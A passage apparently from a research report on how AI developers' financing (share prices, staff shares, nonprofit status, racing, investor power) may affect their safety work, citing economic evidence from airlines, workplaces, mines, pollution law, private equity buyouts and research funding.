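### The share price

A stock-market listing removes the venture fund's deadline, but managers may then worry about the next set of accounts. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, shows how this could cause harm even if investors are perfectly rational. Managers can raise this year's profit by skipping investments that outsiders can't see, and the share price rises because investors use this year's profit to predict later ones. Investors know that managers skip these investments, so they discount reported profits. But they would apply the same discount to a company whose manager stopped,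 making it look worse than it is. Managers at every company therefore keep skipping good investments, even though investors aren't fooled.

In Stein's model, managers approve a hidden investment only if its return is at least h, where

1 + h = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πa/r)

Here r is the return shareholders require, and h is the return managers demand before they invest. π is the weight managers put on today's share price, perhaps because they are about to sell some of their shares or fear a takeover. The quantity a is how much investors change their forecast of future profits when this year's profit changes. If π is zero, h equals r and managers make every worthwhile investment. If r is 10%, π is 0.1 and a is 0.5, managers demand a return of 83%. For a young firm whose current profits reveal little about its future, a might be 0.05, and managers would then demand 28%.

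Shareholder pressure reduces only the investments that shareholders can't see. They can see a new data centre and give the managers credit for it, and accounts report research spending as a separate item. But accounts don't usually show how much of the research is safety research, so a developer under pressure could move people from safety to products while keeping its total research spending steady or even raising it.

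Michael Jensen, Meckling's co-author, argued that caring about share prices doesn't make managers short-sighted, because in an efficient market, destroying long-term value would lower the share price. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains why even short-term shareholders might accept investments that take a long time to pay off. The price rises as soon as the market expects the payoff, so they can sell at a gain long before it arrives. Jensen also cited evidence that share prices rise when companies announce new investments. Stein replies that this is what we should expect if managers announce only projects with excessively high returns. Announced investments are also visible to the market, so managers have the least reason to cut them.

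Jensen's other example was biotechnology start-ups such as Genentech, which had high share prices while losing money. Stein answers that a start-up's current earnings are a poor guide to its future, so investors don't react to them much. A money manager told Stein that analysts joke that they don't worry about such companies' current earnings "until they turn positive." If that holds for AI, the pressure on a listed developer may be weak in the first years after listing and should grow as its profits become steady.

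### Shares for the staff

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to abandon their social commitments. Suppose a company avoids a profitable but harmful business, and a buyer who plans to enter it offers shareholders a higher price. Many small shareholders sell, even if they would rather the company stayed as it was, because each knows that one sale won't decide the outcome. A board that wants to keep control expects such a bid and enters the harmful business itself. Hart and Zingales suggest moving power from shareholders to the board or a controlling owner.

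*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic did roughly this and may have guarded against the wrong people. Start-ups have little cash, so they pay scarce researchers and suppliers of computing power partly in shares. Employees paid only a salary want a stable company, but those who also hold valuable shares may prefer that it take risks for profit. Unlike ordinary shareholders, these employees can also cripple the company by leaving. In February 2024 OpenAI's staff could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. The chapter's main example is the staff revolt that helped reverse the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Its explanation of the revolt is openly speculative. Staff may have wanted to protect the value of their shares, but they may also have trusted Altman more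 than they trusted the board.

Scarce researchers can also use this power to promote safety, by refusing to work for a developer they consider reckless. Owning shares makes refusal more expensive for them, but it also gives them more to lose from a scandal. In the liability example, owners with more at stake likewise had more reason to take the precaution. The theory therefore predicts that employees will resist delays that threaten a share sale, but not that they will tolerate every danger.

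One possible remedy is to give staff more shares if the developer meets safety targets. This would require a fair measure of safety, though, and such awards typically run for three years, while some dangers may take far longer to appear. Another option in the chapter is special debt that would let developers pay staff in cash. Some of these bonds need no repayment if the company meets social goals, and others turn into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would dilute everyone else's stake. The main obstacle, according to the chapter, is the limited supply of money from investors willing to buy such bonds.

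### What a nonprofit protects and what it gives up

If shares cause these problems, a founder could instead set up a nonprofit, which has no shares and can't pay any surplus it earns to owners. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that this restriction helps when buyers or donors can't check what they are getting, a situation he called contract failure. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* uses the example of famine relief, where a donor can't easily see whether food reached a distant country and might not trust a company that could keep the money. Published safety research is a public good, meaning that it benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and Hansmann (1981) also considers such goods in *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law*.

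In 2001, the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer built a model in which founders give up profit to convince customers that they won't cheat. Suppose that secretly cutting quality would save 10, and that the manager would feel too guilty to do it for a personal gain worth less than 6. A manager who owns the business would cut quality and keep the 10. The manager of a nonprofit could spend the 10 only on things like nicer offices, which are worth perhaps 5 to the manager, and so wouldn't cut quality. Customers who understand this will pay the nonprofit more.

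*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) disputes the conclusion and finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. It objects to comparing the two managers' benefits from cheating with each other. In the example, the nonprofit manager behaves well only because the benefit from cheating (5) is less than the guilt (6). If the guilt were 4, both managers would cheat. Shareholders can also be useful. *Agents Without Principals* argues that a nonprofit with nobody demanding profits may become wasteful, or spend money on activities its supporters wouldn't choose to fund.

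For AI, the theory applies best to a donor who pays for safety research and can't judge the work. Nonprofit status protects strangers much less. A nonprofit that exists to build powerful AI quickly has no more reason to consider their interests than a company does, unless its stated purpose includes those interests and somebody enforces that purpose.

Nonprofit status limits a developer's access to capital because a nonprofit has no shares to sell. It has to rely on gifts, loans and its own surplus, and banks are reluctant to lend to young organisations with uncertain prospects. Nonprofit status may therefore protect quality best in laboratories too small to compete at the frontier.

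### Competition as a rival explanation

Developers might neglect safety even if none of them had investors. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that race to build a transformative AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI turns out safe. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity.

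Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by Δ, and it chooses safety s. The other team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. If it does, it gets almost s − Δ, and if it accepts defeat it gets (1 − e)s. The leader therefore stays ahead only if

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If each team thinks the other's victory is as bad as a disaster, enmity is 1 and the safety level falls to 0.2.

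This race could happen among governments or foundations as well as companies, but investors can make it better or worse. If they fund more entrants, the leader will probably have a smaller lead. But Microsoft and Nvidia own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they have less reason than either company's managers to care which one wins. If they had real influence over the two companies, they might slow the race.

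More money for everyone could also go either way. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If a developer doubles both uses, the odds that it avoids a disaster change by a factor of

2^(α − θβ)

Between identical rivals, cheaper computing makes a disaster less likely only if θ is below α/β. Here α and β measure how fast safety and performance improve with computing power, and θ measures how much harder it becomes to keep a system safe as its performance improves. This is a version of the "safety tax", the extra cost of making an AI system safe. If α and β are both 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster improve by 19% when θ is 0.5 and worsen by 16% when θ is 1.5. Plentiful investment should have much the same effect as cheaper computing, since it lets every developer buy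 more computing power.

A small discount for a single developer can make everyone less safe, because its rival cuts back on safety to keep up. A very large discount makes a disaster unlikely, because the rival can hardly compete and the favoured developer can afford both performance and safety. Jensen and colleagues find that even a subsidy to a somewhat more safety-conscious developer often reduces overall safety. A philanthropist who backs the more careful of two close competitors could therefore do harm. These results come from computer solutions for chosen values rather than mathematical proofs, and they assume a fixed prize for winning.

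### Whether investors can force a decision

It is unclear whether investors can get what they want when managers disagree. *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important* (2024), an online post from a training programme for AI safety researchers, argues that over many years, companies that ignore profit tend to go bankrupt or never find funding. It also argues that in any particular year, investors often fail to stop even ruinous decisions, as happened at the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

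Investors' formal powers come from votes, board seats and contracts. Kaplan and Stromberg (2002) found that venture investors take more control and cash-flow rights in riskier investments. AI developers are risky investments, but founders with many willing investors can refuse such terms, as Liang Wenfeng did at DeepSeek.

American courts generally don't second-guess business decisions that directors make with care and without conflicts of interest. A board that delayed a model for safety reasons would therefore have little to fear from investors' lawsuits, even at an ordinary company. Directors of a public benefit corporation have somewhat more explicit legal protection, but outsiders can't sue if the board neglects their interests. Hart and Zingales write that many directors believe they must maximise shareholder value, and that belief can change their decisions as much as a real duty would,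 even if it is mistaken.

Investors' informal power is probably more important. An investor with no votes can still refuse to join the next funding round. A commenter on the 2024 post argues that future investors also watch how a developer treats its present ones. The threat is more immediate when the investor is also a supplier. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

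Investors' power probably has less effect on whether a model comes out in March or May than on how much the developer can spend. It is also hard to observe, because managers who expect investors to object may never propose a safer plan. The most useful evidence would come from open disagreements and sudden changes in a developer's need for money.

| Mechanism | What it predicts | What would count against it |
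|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | Firms whose owners have little left to lose take less care. Richer firms take more, except over harms too large for them to pay. | Care doesn't change when a firm's finances do. |
| Unmeasured work | Where pay follows revenue or release dates, safety testing shrinks and visible reliability holds up. | Safety testing shrinks just as much where pay is flat. |
| Staged funding | Developers short of money postpone safety work before a funding round or a sale. | Safety work is steady through rounds and sales. |
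| Share price | After listing, developers cut work that outsiders can't see, especially once profits are steady. | Hidden and visible investments rise and fall together. |
| Staff shares | Employees with valuable shares oppose costly delays more than salaried colleagues do. | Both groups take the same positions. |
| Nonprofit status | Nonprofits provide better quality where buyers can't check it, but grow more slowly. | Quality is the same once size and customers are similar. |
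| Competition | Safety falls when a rival draws level, whoever pays for the research. | Only investor-funded developers cut back. |
| Investor power | Managers give up plans when investors threaten to withhold money. | Managers defy investors and still raise what they need. |

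## Evidence from other industries on finance and safety

Most of these predictions are hard to test on AI developers, but economists have tested several of them in industries that record accidents. The studies mostly cover companies that are short of money, deep in debt or under new owners, and hardly any cover venture capital.

### When money runs short

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that they had more accidents after less profitable years. If an airline's operating margin (its profit before interest and tax, as a share of sales) was 7.6 percentage points higher, its expected accident rate the next year was 7.4% lower. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is one fewer accident per four million flights.

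An accident can also lower an airline's profits, so Rose used profits from the previous year. Some managers may be good at both making money and keeping planes safe, but differences between airlines' managers can't fully explain the effect, because it was larger when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years.

At small airlines, the same improvement in margin cut accidents by roughly 15 to 20%, while large airlines showed no clear effect. Accidents are rare, averaging 1.3 a year per airline, so the gap between small and large airlines could be chance. The gap is much clearer in reports of near misses and other hazards, but those depend on what airlines choose to report. Rose suggests the gap may exist because large airlines can raise money more easily or because regulators watch them more closely.

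*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) cites a finding by Phillips and Sertsios (2013) that airlines in financial distress mishandle more baggage and have fewer on-time arrivals. A recession or bad management could cause both the distress and the poor service, so this comparison alone can't show that one caused the other. But it suggests that distress damages ordinary reliability, which passengers can easily see, as well as less visible aspects of safety.

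Cohn and Wardlaw's own study is much broader. They matched government injury records for about 25,000 American workplaces to the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points of its assets, injuries the next year were 5.6% higher. High debt predicted later injuries, but injuries didn't predict later debt. Even so, Cohn and Wardlaw don't treat this as strong evidence of cause, and they look at three events that changed some companies' cash and not others':

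- In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Injuries fell at companies with foreign profits, compared with similar workplaces whose owners had none.
- Credit markets froze in 2007 and 2008. Injuries rose at companies that had a lot of debt to repay just then.
- Oil went from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008. As it rose, injuries fell at the workplaces of oil companies that had nothing to do with oil.

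For a cash-flow change of one standard deviation (a typical difference between companies), the estimated change in injuries is between 8.4% and 11.9%. The actual cash-flow changes in these events were smaller, and the tax holiday reduced injuries by only about 2.4%. All three tests have flaws. For example, injury rates in the two groups of companies were already diverging before the credit crisis, and the oil result is based on only 19 companies. Still, Cohn and Wardlaw argue that it would be a strange coincidence if unrelated flaws pushed all three estimates in the same direction.

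Most of the other research reviewed also links debt to worse safety. Product recalls and deaths in Chinese coal mines both become more likely as companies take on debt. Filer and Golbe (2003) instead found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt, but their sample was small, and a company can cut safety spending in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule.

Cohn and Wardlaw also find that a company's market value falls after its injury rate rises, by an estimated $99,000 per injury. If that estimate is roughly right, some companies cut safety spending that would have paid for itself. Cutting it saves money immediately, while the benefits of safety arrive slowly and are hard to demonstrate. A shortage of cash can therefore harm safety even when owners have good financial reasons to protect it.

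Lenders can add to the pressure to cut costs. Loans usually include covenants, such as a promise to keep debt below some limit, and lenders gain more say over how a company operates if it breaks one. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that injuries and illnesses among ordinary employees increase after a company breaks a covenant, and attributes the increase to this pressure. Companies that break covenants are already in trouble, so it is difficult to separate the lenders' influence from the effects of that trouble.

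### When business is good

Having more money doesn't always make a company more careful about safety. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied American metal mines as world prices changed. When prices rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules rose substantially, even though the mines were earning more. Events that gave a mine more cash without making its metal more valuable reduced injuries. The results differ because higher prices raise the opportunity cost of safety work. If the price of copper doubles, stopping work for an hour to check a machine costs twice as much in lost sales. Over the range of price changes in the study, this outweighed the benefit of having more money. However, a mine is an unusually simple business, because managers can't influence the price and can raise output by working faster.

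Profit targets can also matter for safety at companies that are doing reasonably well. The blog The Pump Handle describes a study by Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel that found higher injury rates at companies that had just met or slightly beaten stock analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that had beaten them easily or missed them completely. Stein's theory of the share price would predict this, since managers who are close to a target gain most from a cut that investors can't see.

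A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found a similar pattern. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* reports that airlines were safest when their profits were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline's profits differed from its goal, an accident became 7% less likely. This partly conflicts with Rose's finding that the least profitable airlines are the most dangerous. The two studies cover different decades and mostly different airlines, and their results are compatible for very profitable ones. But we can no longer safely assume that each fall in profit makes an airline more dangerous.

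### When somebody else pays for the damage

America's 1980 Superfund law makes companies responsible for toxic sites pay for the clean-up, which costs $43 million on average. If the polluter is a subsidiary worth only $10 million, the other $33 million has to come from elsewhere. For years federal courts disagreed about when the parent company had to pay it. In some regions a parent was liable if it controlled the subsidiary or merely could have done so. In others it was liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud. In 1998 the Supreme Court adopted a narrow rule for parent liability nationwide, which greatly reduced the potential liability of parents in the stricter regions but changed little for parents elsewhere.

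Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this ruling as a natural experiment. Their data cover the plants of 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, about half of them in each kind of region. They compared plants that have the same parent or use the same chemicals. Plants whose parents had gained protection released 5 to 9% more toxic waste into the ground over the next five years. They also made 15 to 17% fewer changes to equipment and production processes to reduce pollution. Output and employment hardly changed, so the extra pollution apparently came from spending less on prevention rather than from producing more.

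As the theory of limited liability predicts, the increase came mainly from financially weak subsidiaries, whose clean-up bills were the ones that might have reached the parent. It also came from parents close to distress and from companies whose executive pay rewarded risk. Investors seem to have understood the stakes, since shares in the most exposed parents gained about 1% around the time of the court's hearing. The evidence has two weaknesses. Plants report their own emissions, and nearly 85% of the records show nothing released into the ground, so a minority of plants must account for the result.

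Financiers' liability matters too. A 1996 law reduced American lenders' liability for clean-up costs on property pledged as collateral. Bellon finds in *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* that borrowers then polluted more and cut their investment in pollution control by 14.7%, with only small changes in production. Since the borrowers' products and customers had not changed, lenders who might have to pay for pollution had apparently been restraining it.

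A company doesn't have to be poor to behave this way. DuPont was one of the most respected companies in America when it caused environmental damage that eventually cost it around a billion dollars. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales read internal documents that came out in court and concluded that polluting had been a rational decision for the company, given the chance of getting caught. Yet preventing the pollution would have cost less than the harm to people's health. This is one company, chosen because something went badly wrong, so we can't infer from it how common such decisions are.

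### When a private equity fund takes over

Private equity funds buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit some years later. Like venture funds, they have a deadline, but they buy established businesses and take full control. If impatient, profit-seeking owners are bad for safety in general, safety should get worse at the companies these funds buy.

In nursing homes, financing affects safety. Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied about 12,400 for-profit American homes between 2000 and 2017, of which private equity funds bought 1,674. The study covered 4.2 million patients on short stays paid for by Medicare, the government's insurance for older people. In a simple before-and-after comparison with other homes, a buyout raised deaths during the stay and the following 90 days by about 2%. But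 the homes also began to admit healthier patients after a buyout, which would hide some of the harm.

To get round this, Gupta and colleagues used the distance between patients and homes, since patients tend to go to a home nearby. How close someone lives to a fund-owned home should have little to do with how ill they are. They found that going to a fund-owned home raised deaths by 11%. On a death rate of roughly 15%, that is between one and two extra deaths for every 100 patients. Nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient, and the homes' interest payments more than tripled. The homes did add registered nurses, and care for the sickest patients seems not to have worsened. Using distance accounts for differences between patients, but it doesn't fully account for differences between the homes the funds chose to buy and other homes.

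Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that injuries per employee fell by 11.1 to 15.0% from the four years before a buyout to the four years after. They used government injury records to study 244 buyouts of listed American companies between 1997 and 2007, and compared the companies' workplaces with others of similar size in the same industry. Inspectors also found fewer violations on surprise visits, so the companies were probably not just hiding injuries. Executives told the researchers about closer monitoring and a return to the core business. However, funds may pick companies that are easy to improve, which could explain some of the decline.

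The injury study's results agree with the earlier work on one point, since injuries fell less where the buyout involved more debt. They fell more at companies that many analysts had followed or whose shareholders had traded often. In an earlier draft, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2018) found no fall when funds bought companies that were already private. Perhaps injuries fell because the buyouts freed companies from the stock market's attention to short-term profit. In the published version, the researchers call any such conclusion speculative, because companies like these differ from others in many ways.

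### Why the results differ

Who bears the cost of harm probably explains a good part of the disagreement. When a worker gets hurt, the employer may face lost production, higher insurance premiums, a lawsuit, a fine and demands for better pay, so even an owner who cares only about profit has reasons to prevent injuries. A nursing home that gives worse care loses much less. Nursing homes get an average of 75% of their revenue from the government, patients usually choose a home by distance, and quality ratings have little or no effect on demand. Quality fell mainly at the homes that relied most on Medicare. Gupta and colleagues also cite a study in which private equity owners increased nurse staffing where homes had to compete for patients and reduced it where they didn't.

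*Does Private Equity Ownership Make Firms Cleaner?* (Bellon, 2022) is a sharper test because it finds both results under the same kind of owner. Companies owned by private equity polluted less if pollution was likely to cost them a lot, and more if it wasn't. Part of the evidence comes from a change that reduced the liability risk for projects on federal land. This suggests that a strongly profit-driven owner strengthens whatever incentives a company already has.

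A more tentative claim is that finance harms safety under three conditions: when cash is scarce, when the company can avoid paying for harm, and when customers or others at risk can't judge quality. The table compares each condition with the main results. Some entries are matters of judgement.

| Result | Was cash scarce? | Could the company avoid paying? | Could those at risk judge quality? |
|---|---|---|---|
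| More airline accidents after bad years | Yes | Partly, near bankruptcy | Hardly |
| More baggage trouble and late flights in distress | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| More workplace injuries with more debt | Yes | Only partly | Partly |
| More mining injuries when prices rise | No | Unclear | Partly |
| More toxic waste after the 1998 ruling | At the companies that drove the result | Yes | Hardly |
| DuPont's pollution | No | Probably, it expected | No |
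| More deaths in nursing homes after buyouts | Debt rose sharply | Unclear | Hardly |
| Fewer workplace injuries after buyouts | Debt rose | Only partly | Partly |

No single condition is present in every harmful case. Customers could see that their bags were missing, and neither DuPont nor the mines in a boom were short of cash. Debt also does not always cause harm, since injuries fell after buyouts that typically added a lot of it. The conditions look more like separate causes of harm than factors that must combine to produce it.

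They also have unequal support. The evidence on liability is the most convincing, because the 1996 law and the 1998 ruling changed who would pay and left most other things alone. The evidence on cash is nearly as good for workplace injuries, thanks to the three events Cohn and Wardlaw used. There is no comparable experiment on customers' ignorance. Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, observes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, although it may be the most important quality of a flight, and attributes this to market failures. That is consistent with passengers being unable to judge safety, but all airlines share the problem, so it can't explain why some are safer than others.

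### What carries over to AI developers

Much of the evidence that finance harms safety shows harm from a lack of money. The leading AI developers can raise tens of billions of dollars, mostly by selling shares. If Cohn and Wardlaw are right, a large share sale should make a struggling developer more careful. The comparison with indebted factories applies better to a start-up with six months of cash left than to the leading developers. It could later apply to the largest developers too, if their revenue fell short of what they have promised to pay for chips and data centres.

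For now, AI developers look more like mines in a price boom. They have plenty of money, but a delay costs them more than it used to because customers are waiting and rivals are close. The mining result suggests that this higher cost of delay can outweigh the safety benefit of having plenty of money. It would apply to any developer with a valuable product, whoever owned it, so it supports the worry about commercial pressure more than the worry about investors in particular.

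Reliability and safety probably respond to different financial pressures. Airlines handled baggage less reliably when they ran short of money, while pollution, which harms outsiders, rose when companies or their lenders no longer expected to pay for it. If the same holds for AI, more investment should help reliability but do little for safety unless somebody can make the developer or its financiers pay for harm. This is only an analogy, and the legal changes behind the pollution evidence concerned damage that the government could find, price and trace to a particular site. It might not be able to do any of this for an AI-assisted epidemic.

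Quality in nursing homes fell even though the government paid most of the bills, because the payments depended too little on how patients fared. If a ministry paid a profit-seeking AI developer for safety work that the ministry couldn't assess, the quality of that work might also fall.

Nobody could repeat Rose's study for catastrophic harm from AI, partly because there is no record of the worst harms. Even with 30 years of data on airlines that averaged more than one accident a year, Rose could only just detect the effect. If ten AI developers each had one serious accident per decade, a 7% improvement would prevent fewer than one accident in ten years, which no statistical test could distinguish from luck.

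Researchers could count smaller incidents instead, but many may go unreported. In Rose's data, international flights had only 1 to 5% as many reported incidents as similar domestic flights, though their accident rate was higher. Rose suspects that many incidents abroad were never reported. Large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable, which might mean that their flights were more dangerous or that they reported more honestly. An AI developer that searches hard for dangerous behaviour in its models and publishes what it finds could likewise appear less safe than one that doesn't search.

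The biggest gap concerns venture capital itself, where the nearest evidence is on fraud. *Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026) covers fraud cases involving 614 venture-backed American start-ups. Among companies that had recently listed on the stock market, where fraud is more likely to come to light, those with venture backing were 54% more likely to face fraud charges than comparable companies without it. Pressure to show rapid growth could explain this, but so could venture funds' preference for founders who make bold promises. Fraud also differs from neglect of safety because its victims often include the investors, who have more reason to stop it than to stop harm to strangers. The fraud figure might therefore understate the safety problem, or it might be unrelated to safety.

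## Evidence on how funding sources change what researchers study

Few researchers have measured how venture capital affects safety, but economists have studied for decades how different kinds of funding affect research. They mostly count patents, papers and citations. These counts can show that researchers changed direction, but not whether the new direction was safer.

### Venture capital: more patents, in fewer fields

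Industries that receive more venture capital file more patents, but this may be because investors choose industries where inventions are already on the way. *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation* (Kortum and Lerner, 2000) addresses this problem partly by using a change in American pension rules. Pension managers had to invest with the care of a "prudent man", which seemed to rule out risky start-ups. In 1979 the Department of Labor accepted that a small risky holding can be prudent within a diversified portfolio. Pension money then flowed into venture funds for reasons unrelated to any particular invention.

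Kortum and Lerner found that increases in venture capital were associated with significantly more patents across 20 industries over three decades. From 1983 to 1992, venture capital was less than 3% as large as research spending, but it may have accounted for 8% of industrial innovations. In a version of the paper quoted by SSTI, a nonprofit that follows American innovation policy, a dollar of venture capital produced about three times as many patents as a dollar of ordinary corporate research.

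More patents don't necessarily mean more progress. In *Venture Capital and Industrial Innovation*, Hirukawa and Ueda confirmed that venture capital increases patenting and found that the effect grew stronger in the late 1990s. But they found no effect on the growth of total factor productivity, which is the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Venture-backed companies may patent more of what they invent, or the benefits may appear in other industries.

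Venture money doesn't seem to go to timid research either. Lerner and Nanda (2020), in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, cite a study of American patents from 1976 to 2017 in which venture-backed companies were two to four times as likely as others to have filed the most influential ones. They worry that the money reaches so few fields. Between 2008 and 2017, the ten most common patent classes made up 48% of venture-backed companies' patents, compared with 24% for everyone else's top ten.

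Venture funds have deadlines, so they prefer ideas whose value becomes clear quickly. A software company can find out within months whether customers want its product, while a company developing a new material may need many years. Returns have followed the same pattern, with venture investments in software earning 24% a year before fees between 1991 and 2019, compared with 13% in healthcare and 2% in clean technology. In the 1970s, the early venture firm Charles River Ventures invested its first fund in companies that included an electric-car maker, a designer of pig farms and a developer of birth control for dogs. By the end of 2019, about 90% of its companies were in information technology.

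A few large investors also strongly influence what smaller ones fund. Lerner and Nanda examined 985 venture firms and found that the top 50 raised half the money. Small early investors depend on large ones to pay for later rounds, so they avoid ideas that the large ones won't want to fund.

This doesn't prove that venture capital made research narrower, since founders in other fields may never have asked for it, and Lerner and Nanda call this part of their argument speculative. But it suggests that a new way of building AI that might prove safer in ten years would, like clean energy, struggle to find investors. A tool that catches a chatbot's mistakes would have less trouble, because it is ordinary software that customers can try next week.

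### What happens after a stock-market listing

A stock market listing changes a company's owners on a known date, which makes its effects easier to study. The quality of technology companies' patents falls after they list, but the fall begins two years before the listing. Companies may choose to list just after a breakthrough, when their shares will sell for the most, so the quality of their patents might have fallen even without the listing.

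Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared companies that listed with companies that filed to list and then withdrew. Companies with poor prospects are more likely to withdraw, so Bernstein used changes in share prices on NASDAQ, the technology-heavy American stock exchange, during the two months after each filing. More companies withdraw when the market falls, and the fall has little to do with whether one company's research is better than another's.

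An example adapted from an earlier draft, Bernstein (2011), with invented numbers, shows why this helps. Suppose strong, middling and weak companies are equally common. Without a stock market listing, their later patents would score 10, 6 and 2 for quality, respectively. Listing lowers any score by 2 points. Strong companies always list, middling ones list only if the market rises, and weak ones never list.

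| Company | If the market rises | If the market falls |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lists, scores 8 | Lists, scores 8 |
| Middling | Lists, scores 4 | Withdraws, scores 6 |
| Weak | Withdraws, scores 2 | Withdraws, scores 2 |

Listing lowers quality by 2 points for the company whose decision depended on the market. Average quality is 4.7 in a rising market and 5.3 in a falling one, a difference of about 0.67. Only one company in three changed its decision because of the market, so the effect on that company is three times as large. Comparing the companies that listed, which average 6.7, with those that withdrew, which average 3.3, would wrongly suggest that listing raises quality.

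Bernstein (2017), in *Innovator's Dilemma*, studied companies that filed to go public between 1985 and 2003, of which 1,488 listed and 323 withdrew. The study reports that patent quality, measured by citations, fell by about 40% over the five years after a listing, compared with companies that stayed private, while the number of patents hardly changed. Inventors became about 18% more likely to leave, and the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48%. The listed companies partly made up for this by buying other firms, which supplied roughly 30% of their patents, and the patents they bought were better than their own.

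Stein's theory of the share price predicts something like this, because shareholders can see a company buy a promising start-up but can't easily judge a risky project in its own laboratory. The fall was also much bigger at companies whose chief executive didn't chair the board and so had less protection from shareholders (Andrews, 2013). But Bernstein can't rule out that the fall happened because inventors who can sell their shares, or who own a smaller part of the company, have less reason to attempt something difficult.

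Listing on a stock exchange may well lead a company to spend more on research while making that research less adventurous. *The Long and the Short of It*, a study of American tax returns, finds that listed companies invest more than comparable private ones, especially in research and development. They also devote a larger share of their investment to research after listing, and reduce that share if they return to private ownership. *Want your company to remain innovative?* (2015) describes another study, in which companies introduced more innovations after listing but less groundbreaking ones. If the same holds for AI developers, total research spending would be a poor guide to what a newly listed developer has stopped doing.

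This could help or harm AI safety. A developer that avoids long shots might drop exploratory safety research, which is hard to explain to shareholders, but it might also drop radical new designs that nobody knows how to control. The companies Bernstein studied were also far smaller than today's leading AI developers, and 95 of the 323 withdrawals came in 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst. Bernstein adds in *IPOs and Innovation* (2012) that society may not lose when inventors leave, since they can pursue their ideas in new companies, and that the prospect of a listing may encourage people to start companies.

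### Research that takes a long time to pay off

The example of the developer with 100 researchers depended heavily on how long safety work takes to pay off. Cancer research provides a real test of whether companies avoid slow projects. To get a cancer drug approved, a company usually has to show that the drug helps patients live longer. A trial can show this quickly if most patients would die within a year, but it takes much longer if most would survive for a decade.

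*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) gives two prostate cancer treatment trials as an example. A private company paid for the trial for patients with advanced cancer, which took 3 years. The government's National Cancer Institute paid for the trial for patients with early cancer, which took 18 years. Between 1973 and 2011, nearly 12,000 cancer trials were open to patients whose cancer had spread to other parts of the body, about 10% of whom survive five years. Just over 6,000 were open to patients with localised cancer, about 70% of whom survive that long. Fewer than 500 aimed to prevent cancer.

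A shortage of good ideas for treating early cancers probably doesn't explain why they get fewer trials. For some cancers, regulators accept a surrogate endpoint, a result other than survival that a trial can measure sooner. Among those cancers, longer patient survival wasn't associated with fewer trials.

Even a planner who cared only about patients would do somewhat less research that takes a long time to produce results, because an early cure is worth more than a late one. Publicly funded trials became scarcer as the wait for results grew, but the drop was larger for privately funded trials. All six drugs that American regulators had approved to prevent cancer relied on either surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials. Budish and colleagues estimate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of the long waits.

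The companies may have been impatient, but patents could also explain their behaviour. An American patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies usually apply when they discover a drug rather than when they start selling it. If the patent term starts when the trial does, a drug that needs a 3-year trial has 17 years of protection left when the trial ends, while one that needs an 18-year trial has 2. Even a very patient owner would prefer the first drug. Budish and colleagues can't tell how much of the gap comes from patents and how much from impatience. Medical Xpress (2015) quotes Williams saying that the finding doesn't mean the companies are "doing anything wrong", given the incentives they face.

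The result is closely relevant to AI safety if impatience explains the gap, but much less so if patents explain most of it, because a long wait doesn't use up a patent in safety work. Either way, there may be a remedy that doesn't require new owners. Like a surrogate endpoint, a safety test that customers and regulators accepted today might shorten the wait for a return on safety work. But the test would have to predict real danger, and developers could learn to pass it without making their systems safer.

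### When public money disappears

In 2004 the American government cut the university computer science budget of DARPA, its military research agency, from $214 million to $123 million. One reason it gave was that companies were paying for more university research. This assumes that company money can replace public money, an assumption that *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) tests.

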